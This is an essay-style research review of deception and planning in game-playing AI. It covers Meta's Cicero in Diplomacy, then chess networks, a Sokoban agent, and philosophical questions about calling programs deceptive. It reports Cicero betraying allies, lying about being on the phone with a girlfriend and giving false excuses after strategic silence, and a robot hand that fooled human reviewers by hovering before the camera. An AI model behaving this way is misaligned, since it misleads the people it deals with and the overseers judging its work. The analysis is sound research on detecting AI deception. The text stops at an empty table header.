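Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Their method makes Cicero's messages match its current plan. To train the language model, they first labeled millions of human messages with the orders each one implied. They trained the network that produced these labels on data that excluded the 5% of turns most likely to contain lies. They identified those turns by estimating how likely the other player was to complain afterwards with a message such as "you lied to me last turn".

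The language model still learned from the full set of conversations, including the lies. If a human player promised to support a move and then attacked, the message would ideally be labeled "support", to match the promise. The model therefore learned to write messages that fit whatever orders it is given. Cicero's honesty depends on giving the model the orders Cicero intends to play.

In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) dispute the claim that Cicero was honest. They also quote Mike Lewis of Meta, who made the stronger claim that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. They conclude from the game records that Cicero betrayed allies, told outright lies and engaged in premeditated deception.

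The betrayals are consistent with how Cicero plans. In one game, it agreed with England to keep troops out of an area and soon afterwards proposed to Germany a joint attack on England. In another, playing Austria, Cicero attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to attack first. Cicero may have predicted this, but its language model receives only the orders, not the reasons for them, so the reply is weak evidence of why Cicero attacked.

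Cicero's outright lie was about something outside the game. After a ten-minute technical failure, a player asked Cicero where it had been, and it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Meta's researchers knew that the language model tended to invent personal details, and they blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce this. Making messages match planned orders cannot prevent such lies, because the orders only cover moves in the game.

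Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, gives an insider's account that Dharna and colleagues published in 2026. He says that Cicero generally did not lie about its plans. When it was about to attack a player, it often stopped writing to that player, because a filter had rejected all the honest messages as disadvantageous. (The filter described in 2022 removes only three of eight candidates, so other filters may have contributed, or the version that Zijlstra recalls may have been stricter.)

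On the following turn, Cicero would often apologise for not having seen the player's message in time. Zijlstra says this excuse worked surprisingly well unless Cicero repeated it to the same person. He thinks the language model copied it from human players, who often say the same after a silence. So even if Cicero never misstated its current plan, it could mislead people by staying silent and then giving a false excuse.

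### Testing one transcript

Park and colleagues accuse Cicero of premeditated deception in a game where it played France. They say Cicero first agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero did not break its promise through a change of mind, because it had planned the attack before making the promise.

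The order of the messages does not settle the question, because Cicero replanned after every message. It could have dropped the attack while talking to England and returned to it later, but that would take two changes of plan. A simpler possibility is that the machine writing to England was using a slightly older plan. Meta used a separate machine for the conversation with each player so that Cicero could reply quickly in five-minute negotiations, and the machine writing to England did not restart its work when Germany sent a message.

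Cicero offered to help *if* someone invaded, but an intent can only list definite orders, so the filter for contradictions might easily miss a conditional promise. In tests, the filter caught only about 65% of the messages that contradicted Cicero's intended orders, and the test set contained just 20 such messages.

One of Cicero's filters selects messages for their effect on the recipient. It compares expected scores, so it can favour a reassuring message over a more revealing one if the reassurance makes England less likely to defend the North Sea. However, the filter accounts only for the recipient's moves on the current turn, and it does not create a false alliance to exploit several turns later.

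The transcript is therefore good evidence that Cicero misled England, but much weaker evidence that it planned to do so in advance. A record of the orders Cicero intended when it sent each message would show whether the promise was already false. Park and colleagues define deception as a regular pattern of behaviour that produces false beliefs and serves some goal other than truth, whether or not the system intends to deceive. We would need counts from many games to establish how regular the pattern is.

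Such behaviour does not require language. Zijlstra recalls a game against Diplodocus, Meta's program for the version of Diplomacy without messages. Diplodocus, playing Italy, entered his Austrian territory early on but then repeatedly ordered its units to support his, with no tactical benefit. He took this as an offer of friendship and left himself slightly exposed, and Diplodocus immediately attacked. Its earlier support may have been the best move each time, so here too it is unclear whether the program planned ahead.

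### Counting broken promises

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues measured how often Cicero and human players broke promises in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). The researchers ran 24 games, each with two to four human players and Cicero in the remaining seats. The human players knew that programs were taking part. Cicero won 20 of the games.

The researchers trained a parser to turn English messages into a structured form that identifies the moves discussed. If Germany agrees to move to Sweden, for example, the parser should extract that move, and the researchers count a broken promise if it is missing from Germany's final orders. To measure persuasion, they also asked people to enter their planned orders before negotiating, and they recorded Cicero's planned orders. An attempt succeeds if the recipient makes a suggested move that was not in their original plan.

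| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken promises detected | Share of messages | Successful attempts at persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% | 7.0% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 21.1% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are both more deceptive and more persuasive than Cicero, but the evidence for the second claim is stronger. When they checked a sample of messages, 81% of the successful persuasion attempts their method detected were genuine, compared with 51% of the broken promises. With so many false alarms, a modest difference in how well the parser handles human and machine writing could change the comparison of deception.

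The comparison also depends on dividing by the number of messages. Cicero wrote about twice as many messages per game as a human player did. Dividing instead by the number of seats each occupied gives about 1.3 detected broken promises per game for Cicero and 1.4 for a human player. The share of promises each broke would be a better measure, but the researchers do not report how many promises each made.

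The method also misses several ways of misleading people. It looks for specific moves, so it cannot detect a player who agrees to a general alliance and then betrays it, and it does not count the silence that Zijlstra describes. However, a broken promise does not have to be a lie, since a player may change plans later without telling anyone.

Human players, however, marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. But they were poor at detecting lies. People admitted to 45 lies in messages to other human players, and the recipients identified only five. They may have suspected Cicero more partly because they knew they were playing against programs.

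### Punishment and reputation

People also lied to Cicero more often than to each other. They marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies, or about 5.3%, compared with 2.0% of their messages to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people believed Cicero would not hold a grudge. Cicero can respond to an attack and to angry messages, but it has no separate record of who has lied to it.

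In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022), Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind built agents that could agree on moves before submitting their orders. Agents that broke these agreements gained an advantage over agents that kept them, but the advantage shrank sharply when the other agents were inclined to punish broken agreements. This is more direct evidence about reputation than Cicero's games provide, because the researchers changed how agents responded to a broken agreement and observed the effect. However, the agents negotiated through formal proposals, and the punishment took place within a single game.

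The league hid usernames during play, so people could not identify Cicero by name, even though some met it in as many as 11 games. An ally whom Cicero betrayed in one game therefore had no straightforward way to hold the betrayal against it in the next.

Cicero also could not carry a reputation from one game to the next. Its networks received only the current game's messages and orders, and its value estimate predicted that game's final score. Losing a potential ally's trust in later games could not lower this estimate, even if the same people were likely to meet again.

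In the 2024 games, players who had faced Cicero before were better at identifying it than newcomers. Players might also learn to distrust programs that play like Cicero, even without knowing which program they had met. That distrust could hurt Cicero in later games, but nothing in its planning would lead it to protect its reputation.

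## Whether networks sacrifice and look ahead without search

Cicero plans before each turn, and AlphaZero examines many thousands of positions before each move. When such a program gives something up, its search may have found the later gain. The trained network would then only need to recognise a good position when the search reached it, and might hold no information about payoffs several moves away. Researchers can check this by having the network choose moves without search and by studying what it computes in a single pass.

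### Chess networks playing alone

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained networks to imitate Stockfish 16. They took positions from 10 million online games, ran Stockfish for a twentieth of a second on each legal move, and recorded its estimate of the chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion examples. Their largest network scores every legal move and plays the highest-scoring one, without exploring any replies.

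The network earned a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, a level that Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster, but only 2299 in a tournament against other programs. The table gives ratings from that tournament and the share of 10,000 puzzles that each program solved completely.

| Program | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | None beyond scoring each legal move | 2299 | 95.4% |
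| AlphaZero, policy only | None | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value estimate only | One move | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | None | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value estimate only | One move | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, as used for the training examples | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Search adds 566 rating points to Leela's policy and 693 to AlphaZero's, but Leela's policy solves nearly nine puzzles in ten without it. Both programs do better when they try each legal move and compare the resulting value estimates, which is a search one move deep.

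Several things may explain the gap between 2895 and 2299. Ruoss and colleagues note that people and programs seldom play each other on Lichess, so their ratings may not be comparable, and that programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely. People also tend to resign lost positions, whereas programs play on, and the network sometimes had trouble finishing. If several moves all seemed certain to win, it could switch between winning plans without completing one. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish pick the move when the network scored its top five moves above 99%, so the network had some help from search in positions it was already winning.

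*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids the word "grandmaster" for such networks. Online ratings run well above in-person ratings, and nobody has tested the networks at the slow time controls of serious tournaments. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reports matching the earlier results with one thirtieth of the computation by adapting the design to chess.

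### Search in training

These networks play without search, but they learned from it. Ruoss and colleagues' network imitated Stockfish, and Leela's policy, like AlphaZero's, learned from the results of tree search. Their good play can therefore show that a network stores information about delayed payoffs, but not that it could have learned this information without search. DeepNash is better evidence for that, because it learned Stratego without search.

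Miłosz and colleagues removed search from the last part of a chess network's training. They trained one of Leela's larger networks, rated 2374 without search, for 2,000 more steps on games against itself in which neither side searched. The reward depended only on the game's result. Most versions also had a penalty that kept the new policy either close to the old one or spread over many moves.

The best version gained 17 rating points, with a 95% interval of about 8 points either way. It was the best of many configurations, so some of that gain is probably luck. Improvements in finding forced mates were clearer. The original network solved 99.9% of mates in one, 77.2% of mates in four and 58.0% of mates in five. One retrained version solved 81.4% of mates in four.

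However, the extra training mostly reordered moves that the network already rated highly. Miłosz and colleagues examined 390 positions in which the original network had chosen wrongly and given the right move a probability below 5%. Neither of the two versions they studied in detail chose the right move in any of these positions. Two thousand steps are very few compared with the original training, so longer self-play might do more. But this experiment gives no sign that self-play without search teaches the network sacrifices that it hadn't learned from the earlier, search-based training.

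### Tracing a future move inside Leela

A network could solve puzzles by recognising familiar patterns, such as an exposed king, without using any information about later moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested whether Leela's policy network also uses *look-ahead*, meaning information about future moves within its single pass. Each of the network's 15 layers updates a separate set of internal numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares.

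In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn must take it, and then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The mate is the third move in their numbering, which counts each side's moves separately. If the network looks ahead, one might expect it to use information about h4 when choosing the first move.

The researchers tested this with *activation patching*. They first ran the network on the puzzle, then on a slightly altered position, for example with one piece added or removed, in which its preferred move changed. Then they reran the original puzzle, replacing the activations for one square at one layer with those from the altered position. If the right move's probability fell sharply, the network needed the information stored there.

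Jenner and colleagues found that, about two thirds of the way through the network, patching the square of the third move had an average effect equivalent to lowering the right move's probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, had an average effect equivalent to lowering it from 50% to only 37%.

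*Attention ablation* tests how information travels between squares. Each attention head in Leela's layers uses a 64 × 64 table of weights that sets how much information each square receives from every other. Jenner and colleagues set one of the 4,096 weights in one head to zero, which stopped that head from moving information from the third move's square to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this did at least as much damage as a fall from 50% to 18% in the probability Leela gives the correct move. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero had much less effect.

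The third method was *probing*, which Raiman and colleagues also used on OpenAI Five. A probe predicted the third move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy. This result is weaker evidence by itself, because a probe can find information that the network never uses. Together with the two interventions, it is good evidence that information about the third move affects Leela's choice of the first.

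The evidence for look-ahead comes from a selected kind of position. Jenner and colleagues wanted positions where simple rules of thumb fail, so they kept about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's policy solved and a weaker version did not. In 83% of these, the opponent's reply went to the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of the puzzles before selection. The effects were stronger when both moves went to the same square. They suggest that some parts of the network may specialise in sacrifices, and they do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

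*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer solutions. Patching the square of the fifth move also affected the choice of the first move in most types of puzzle. A probe for the seventh move had low accuracy, but higher than a probe on an untrained network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move, which is the player's own fourth, is near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

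The results depended heavily on the type of puzzle. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues singled out mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player's next move went elsewhere, as in the knight example. When the first three moves all went to different squares, no single head stood out. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with alternative solutions. Disturbing the squares in one line often made the network switch to the other, so it probably considers more than one continuation.

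Seven moves along a few lines is far less than AlphaZero's search examines. The experiments show that the network uses information about particular later moves, but not that it works through moves in order, evaluates each result and goes back, as a search program does.

### Solutions that disappear before the output

Even if Leela's network can look ahead, it often does not play the sacrifices it has found, according to Sandmann and colleagues. To see which moves the network would choose if it stopped at a given layer, they switched off all later layers and passed that layer's activations to the policy output.

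When these shortened networks played as separate programs, their ratings rose with depth, from 609 after the first layer to 1082 after the eleventh, 1670 after the fourteenth and 2268 for the full network. But on some puzzles, a network cut off at an earlier layer chose the winning move and the full network chose another. Sandmann and colleagues call these puzzles "forgotten", though "overridden" describes the result more directly.

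In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the overridden ones involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of those the network solved. The share was even higher in the collection of 8,648 overridden puzzles mentioned earlier, but Sandmann and colleagues selected those for difficulty, so the general set gives the fairer comparison. In the 8,648 puzzles, more than three quarters of the right moves gave check and a similar share were captures, but the network chose a quiet move in 68.3% of cases.

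The middle layers may simply favor checks and captures, in which case they would choose the right move in many puzzles by accident, and the later layers would not be discarding a real solution. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the overridden puzzles. Patching and ablation had similar effects to those on solved puzzles, though somewhat smaller, and a probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In a mate-in-two puzzle, cutting the single attention connection reduced the right move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The network was therefore using information about the later move even though it did not choose the right first move.

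The timing also makes it less likely that a middle layer arrived at the right move by chance. In 63.4% of the overridden puzzles, that move remained the network's first choice until the last processing step.

### Testing for learned caution

To find out what changed in the later layers, Sandmann and colleagues measured how much each layer's preferred moves would improve features such as the safety of the player's own king. For a feature c and a layer ℓ, they computed

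Δc_ℓ = Σₘ π_ℓ(m) · [c(sₘ) − c(s)],

where s is the position, sₘ is the position after move m, and π_ℓ(m) is the probability the layer gives that move. They took the features from Stockfish 8's handcrafted evaluation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sacrifice lowers king safety by 40 points and a quiet move raises it by 10. A layer that gives them 70% and 30% has a preference of −25, while one that gives them 20% and 80% has a preference of 0. The second layer is more cautious.

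Early and middle layers favoured moves that attacked the opponent's king or created threats. Later layers gave more weight to protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. Sandmann and colleagues think the network learned in training that caution usually works, and that this habit overrides the solution in unusual positions where caution is wrong.

They tested the explanation by *steering*, adding a fixed pattern to the activations while the network runs. They computed the patterns from ordinary positions, tuned each pattern's strength on half of the general puzzles, and tested it on the other half. The most effective pattern made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats. When applied just before the last layer, it raised the share of general puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the separate collection of overridden puzzles.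 Random patterns helped much less.

This is good evidence that caution suppresses winning sacrifices, but weaker evidence that the network had already computed the winning line. In the general set, steering recovered 62.4% of the overridden puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Those puzzles had no earlier correct choice to restore, so at least part of the effect comes from making the network more aggressive, which helps when the answer is usually a forcing move. The tests for look-ahead are better evidence that the network had information about the winning line.

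The caution is partly useful, because a network that always looked for sacrifices would play many bad ones. The last layer causes many of the overrides, but it also adds about 600 rating points. Steering made the network solve 519 general puzzles that it had previously failed, but also fail 129 that it had previously solved. Similarly, when Miłosz and colleagues trained their larger network directly on puzzle solutions, it solved 96.8% of puzzles, up from 93.9%, but lost 258 rating points in full games.

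Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether Leela's training method favored the wrong moves. They ran the training search on the overridden puzzles, and it gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average. The network would therefore have learned the solution if it had trained on these positions, but such positions probably never came up in training. It seems to apply a pattern that works well in ordinary games to positions where that pattern fails.

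Despite this tendency, the complete program can still play these sacrifices. The value output favours the right move in 97.0% of the overridden puzzles, so a search that reaches both positions will usually shift towards the sacrifice. Leela did recover the solutions with enough search. It needed less search when Sandmann and colleagues took the policy from the next-to-last layer, but on puzzles the network already solved, the last layer made the search more efficient.

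Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say exactly how the network produces the caution, and that they tested cause and effect in only one of the several Leela networks where they found overridden puzzles. They add that Stockfish's features, measured just one move ahead, may not match those the network uses.

Two later studies of a larger Leela network offer some support. In one, Miłosz and colleagues report that when the network chose the wrong move in a puzzle, the right move was its second choice 71% of the time. This is consistent with the network often finding a solution and then demoting it, but they did not examine the earlier layers, and near misses can have other causes.

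Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, describe a position in which White's queen can mate in one on h7. The network gave that move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. By changing individual features inside the network, they traced the mistake to too much weight on defence connected with White's g2 pawn. This is a single case, and such mistakes are rare, since the network finds 99.9% of mates in one.

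### Sacrifices that take longer to pay off

The sacrifices in these puzzles lead quickly to a gain. Sandmann and colleagues count a sacrifice whenever the player's material falls below its starting level at some point in the solution, and 45.6% of the solutions in their larger collection end in checkmate. The longest look-ahead that Cruz detected covers only four of the player's own moves. By contrast, AlphaZero waited 31 moves to regain a pawn in one of its games against Stockfish. The puzzle studies therefore provide little evidence about lasting positional sacrifices.

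Ruoss and colleagues asked players of at least National Master strength to review full games their network had played on Lichess. The reviewers found that the network often gave up material for long-term advantages, and they selected several examples.

In one example, the network, playing Black, gave up a rook for a knight with 23...Rxf3. The reviewers call this a correct long-term sacrifice, but the network had regained the material by move 27. By then it had lost a rook and a knight and captured a knight, a bishop and two pawns, so each side had lost 8 points on the usual scale.

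In a longer-lasting sacrifice, the network, again playing Black, gave up a pawn with 21...a4 to put pressure on White's back row. White took the pawn on move 22, and the network did not regain it until move 40. The game ended in a draw. The network chose the sacrifice without exploring continuations, so it must have learned to value the resulting position.

Other sacrifices were mistakes. In one game the network gave up a knight to expose the enemy king. Stockfish evaluated the sacrifice as unsound, but the network won because its opponent blundered six moves later. In another game it gave up a rook for a knight because it rated its position as better, but its evaluation had reversed one move later. The reviewers thought this style worked well against people but less well against engines, which can find the refutation.

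This readiness to sacrifice contrasts with the caution in Leela's policy. The two networks learned from different programs. They also select moves differently: Ruoss and colleagues' network chooses moves by their predicted value, while Leela's policy proposes a move directly. Either difference could affect how readily a network sacrifices. The reviewers didn't count sound and unsound sacrifices, so their comments don't show which network judges sacrifices better.

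### Plans in an agent that never learned from search

Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, can be used to test whether a network trained without search looks ahead. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can prevent a solution many moves later. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent trained on eight-by-eight boards with four boxes. The agent had no built-in model for predicting the next position and no search program to imitate. Its network had a memory that it updated three times before each step.

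Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates their consequences and lets them influence what it does. To look for plans, they trained probes on the agent's memory to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the visible board. Their predictions for individual squares usually joined into paths from boxes to targets.

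The paths changed as the agent computed. In one case the agent started with an obvious but blocked route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one. Other paths grew forwards from a box or backwards from a target, several at a time. Bush and colleagues compare this to a search that starts from both ends. The agent's network appears to have learned something like a search procedure without being programmed with one.

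The Sokoban researchers could make the agent form and carry out different plans by altering the ones in its memory. Raiman and colleagues' study of OpenAI Five did not include such a test, so the Sokoban result is stronger evidence that a network can learn to plan through reward alone.

Sokoban is much simpler than the games in which programs sacrifice and bluff. The whole board is visible, every push has a predictable result, and there is no opponent. The agent has to avoid pushes that look useful but later make the puzzle unsolvable, but it never has to give up something valuable and rely on another player's reply.

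## What it means to say that a program bluffs, sacrifices or waits

Experiments on a network can show that information about a later move affects an earlier one. Whether to call the result a "sacrifice", a "bluff" or "patience" also depends on what people mean when they apply the word to a program. They may mean only that the word lets them predict the program's moves well, or they may mean that something inside the program corresponds to it.

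### Predicting a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. From the *physical stance*, one works out the move from the state of the computer's circuits and the laws of nature. From the *design stance*, one follows its program and assumes that each part does its job. From the *intentional stance*, one assumes that the computer wants to win and knows the rules and the position, then looks for the most rational move.

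Predicting AlphaZero's move in Morphy's position from the design stance would mean working through its simulations until the queen sacrifice had the most visits. The intentional stance takes much less work, because 16.Qb8+ forces mate and a strong program that is trying to win will play it. Dennett noted that the best chess computers were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design, so an opponent's best hope of predicting the computer's move was to work out the best move.

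These predictions depend on what one assumes about the program's goals and information, and they fail where the program plays badly. Dennett claims only that they work often enough to be useful. The predicted move is the same whether one describes the computer as having beliefs and desires or an information store and a set of goals. Dennett calls the computer's rationality "pinched and artificial" because it only plays chess.

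### A queen that comes out early

Dennett also tells of a designer who criticised a rival's chess program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful to opponents, who could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet the program contained no statement that the queen should come out early.

In *Inexplicit Information*, the philosopher Robert Cummins (1986) describes several ways a chess program could end up bringing its queen out too early. One program might consider its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only when no other piece has a good enough move. If it rates moves largely by their aggressiveness, few will qualify early in the game, and it will reach the queen too soon. Another program might compete for the centre with poor tactics, so that good opponents threaten its knights and only the queen can protect them. For comparison,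 Cummins imagines a third program that executes an instruction to bring the queen out early.

All three would fit the designer's remark in ordinary games, but they should respond differently to changes:

| Why the queen comes out early | If the opponent leaves the knights alone | If the designer gives aggression less weight |
|---|---|---|
| The program turns to queen moves too soon | Still early | Later |
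| The knights need protection | Later | Still early |
| The program executes an instruction | Still early | Still early |

Cummins denies that even the third program believes it should bring out its queen. He holds that a belief must be available for reasoning and open to revision in light of evidence. The program merely executes the instruction, as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it.

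The names that programmers choose can hide this difference. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) warned against naming parts of programs after mental states. A researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND", he says, is "merely begging the question" until shown otherwise (quoted in *Wishful mnemonics*, 2023). The researcher should instead call it "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes it understands anything. *Truly Part of You* gives another of his examples, in which a program stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind. The entry looks much less impressive when "STATE-OF-MIND" is renamed "G1073".

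The same test applies to several terms used for game-playing programs. "Regret", in counterfactual regret minimisation, is a running total of differences between payoffs, and the algorithm would work equally well if the total were called G0034. Cicero's "intent" is two sets of orders. The term "belief network" in Ataraxos is better justified, because the network would predict the ranks of hidden pieces whatever it was called, and researchers can measure how accurately it does so.

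### Whether prediction explains anything

One objection to the intentional stance is that predicting behaviour does not explain it. The remark about the queen lets us predict the moves of all three programs without identifying what causes them. According to *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991), the philosopher Jerry Fodor holds that beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in behaviour also exists as a pattern of structures in the brain.

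Dennett replies with pictures of 900 black and white dots. Each has ten rows in which groups of ten black dots alternate with groups of ten white ones, except where random noise has changed dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the stripes and then listing the exceptions takes fewer, unless there is too much noise. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if the description leaves exceptions.

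The same reasoning applies to chess. Dennett remarks that someone taking the intentional stance can usually rule out only about 90% of an opponent's legal moves. If there are 30 legal moves, that leaves three. Specifying one of 30 equally likely moves takes 4.9 bits, while specifying one of three takes 1.6. Assuming that the opponent is trying to win therefore saves about two thirds of the information, as long as the opponent rarely plays a move that was ruled out.

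Dennett also argues that a pattern of this kind can identify a cause. A sign that reads "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer people can read it. Changing its meaning affects the crowd more than changing the colour of its letters, so what people believe after reading it has a testable effect. A system can also follow a rule without containing a written version of it, just as birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics without representing them.

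This is a good answer to the objection that talk of goals and beliefs is just a convenient fiction. But it leaves open which of Cummins's three mechanisms a program has, and a pattern that holds against the usual opponents may fail against others. Dennett accepts that predictions from the design stance override those from the intentional stance when the two conflict. He even allows that two observers could attribute different beliefs to the same person and make different predictions, yet be equally successful in the long run, with no further fact to determine who is right.

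For game-playing programs, however, researchers can often get further evidence by changing the position, the rules or the network's activations and checking whether the program still behaves as the description predicts.

### When a lost piece is a sacrifice

"AlphaZero sacrificed its queen" may mean only that AlphaZero chose a move that left it with less material, by the piece values human players use. That claim is easy to check, but it does not imply that AlphaZero gave up any reward or lowered its own estimate of its chance of winning.

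On a stronger reading, the program represents the loss as a disadvantage and makes the move anyway because of a later gain. There is some evidence about the gain, since disturbing what Leela's network stores about the square of a later move makes the network less likely to choose the right first move. The evidence about the loss is weaker, because it is only a correlation between material and AlphaZero's value estimates. If a network treats the loss as a disadvantage, suppressing its information about the loss should make it more likely to choose the sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues ran a test close to this one. They made Leela's network less sensitive to the opponent's threats, and it solved more puzzles, many of which required sacrifices.

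Researchers could also remove the gain and leave the loss in place. The queen sacrifice that Schut and colleagues found in AlphaZero's search leaves White better if Black's pawn is on h6 but losing if it is on h7. A program that gives up the queen in the first case and keeps it in the second is responding to the gain. One pair of positions would be weak evidence, because the network may have learned suitable moves for each from similar training games. Many pairs, including some unlike anything in training, would be stronger evidence.

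### Whether a bluff needs a model of the opponent

Perolat and colleagues take the intentional stance for convenience in their account of DeepNash's games. They caution that they describe its behaviour "in a way a human observer might naturally interpret it", using terms such as "deception" and "bluffing".

In one example from the DeepNash paper, DeepNash moved a hidden Scout close to the opponent's 10, where the opponent could easily mistake it for the Spy. A few moves later, DeepNash's 7 captured the opponent's 5, which could otherwise have taken the Scout and revealed what it was. A person who played this way would probably be thinking about what the opponent believed. DeepNash has no separate component that estimates the opponent's beliefs or hidden pieces, but its network receives a record of which of DeepNash's own pieces have moved or been revealed, so it has information about what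 the opponent can already rule out.

"It bluffs" can therefore describe quite different processes:

- A stored poker strategy may bet half its worthless hands because those probabilities did well in training, with no estimate of anyone's beliefs during play.
- Ataraxos's belief network estimates which pieces the opponent has, but not what the opponent believes about Ataraxos's pieces.
- Pluribus calculates how likely it would have been to reach the current situation with each possible hand. This is close to what an opponent who knew its strategy would believe about its cards, though a real opponent may believe something else.

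One way to tell them apart is to let the opponent see the bettor's cards. In the earlier example with a pot of 100 and a bet of 100, the opponent will then fold to every strong hand and call every bluff. A bettor who never bluffs wins 50 on average. A person would stop bluffing at once, but a stored strategy's input doesn't include the fact that the opponent can see its cards, so it still bluffs with half its worthless hands and wins only 25.

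Researchers can run a similar test on DeepNash without retraining it, because its input records which pieces have been revealed. If they marked the Scout as revealed, DeepNash should be less likely to move it next to the 10. That result would show that the move depends on concealment, but not that the network estimates the opponent's beliefs, because training could have produced separate responses to hidden and revealed pieces.

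Better evidence would come from finding an estimate of the opponent's guess inside the network and altering it, as Bush and colleagues altered the plans in their Sokoban agent's memory. If the network stops bluffing when the altered estimate makes it treat the Scout as already identified by the opponent, while the board and the record of revealed pieces stay the same, then the estimate helped produce the bluff.

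### What a patient program gives up

A player is patient only if it gives something up by waiting. AlphaZero played 31 moves of one game a pawn down, but it gave up no reward by waiting. Calling the program patient predicts such play fairly well, but so does saying that delay makes no difference to it.

A modified reward could separate the two. In the earlier choice between capturing a rook at once and making three quiet knight moves, suppose that the quiet plan lets the rook escape and that training added 0.05 for capturing a rook, on a scale where a win is +1 and a loss −1. The quiet plan then forgoes 0.05, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of winning by more than 2.5 percentage points, ignoring draws. An agent that plays the quiet plan when the improvement is larger than this, and captures the rook when it is smaller, gives up an immediate reward when a later one is worth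 more. OpenAI Five's shaped reward created choices of this kind, though its designers did not set them up as a test of patience.

Researchers could test whether Libratus slow-plays strong hands for a later gain by deleting the last betting round from the calculation it makes in the third, then comparing how often it checks those hands in the third round with and without the deletion. If it checks them partly to win more in the last round, it should check them less often when that round is deleted. It may not stop completely, since it can also check in order to raise later in the same round.

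If the rules of a game change, a program that searches can use the new rules at once, at least as far ahead as it searches. A network playing without search will usually keep applying what it learned under the old rules. If it still waits when waiting no longer helps, the gain that waiting brought under the old rules explains how training produced the habit, but the network isn't weighing that gain when it chooses its move.

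### Deception with and without intent

The same distinction affects whether a poker bluff counts as deception. Park and colleagues applied a functional definition to Cicero, which requires a regular pattern of false beliefs but no intent. They count Pluribus's bluffs as deception, along with AlphaStar's feints, in which it sent troops to an area as a distraction. They also include a simulated robot hand that human reviewers trained by approving its attempts to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a successful grasp, although it had no awareness of the reviewers.

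Park and colleagues chose a broad definition because they are concerned with risk, and a system can mislead people whatever goes on inside it. They think there are good arguments that some AI systems have beliefs and goals, but their definition does not assume that they do.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses a definition of deception that requires intent. One player deceives another if it intentionally causes the other's decision and the other has a false belief that the first does not share. The paper's example is a war game in which one player knows whether its own army is strong or weak, then defends or retreats. The other player does best to attack only if the first retreats, so a player with a weak army can avoid an attack by defending.

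The test for whether a side intended an outcome is whether it would act differently if that outcome were guaranteed. If a side defends when weak, but would play honestly and retreat if the other side were certain not to attack, then it was defending in order to prevent an attack. This test needs only behaviour, so a definition that requires intent need not require a humanlike mind.

For the bluff in the poker example, fixing the outcome means that the opponent gives up the pot of 100 whether the bettor bets or checks. Both actions then win 100, so we break the tie, for example by charging a fee of 1 for betting. With a worthless hand, checking now wins 100 and betting wins 99. If the program switches to checking, it had been betting to make the opponent fold. A stored strategy computed under the old rules will keep bluffing and fail the test, although the algorithm that produced it would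 learn to check if rerun under the new rules. In that case the intention, if there is one, belongs more to the program and its training together than to the finished program alone.

| Bluffing program | Functional definition | Definition that requires intent |
|---|---|---|
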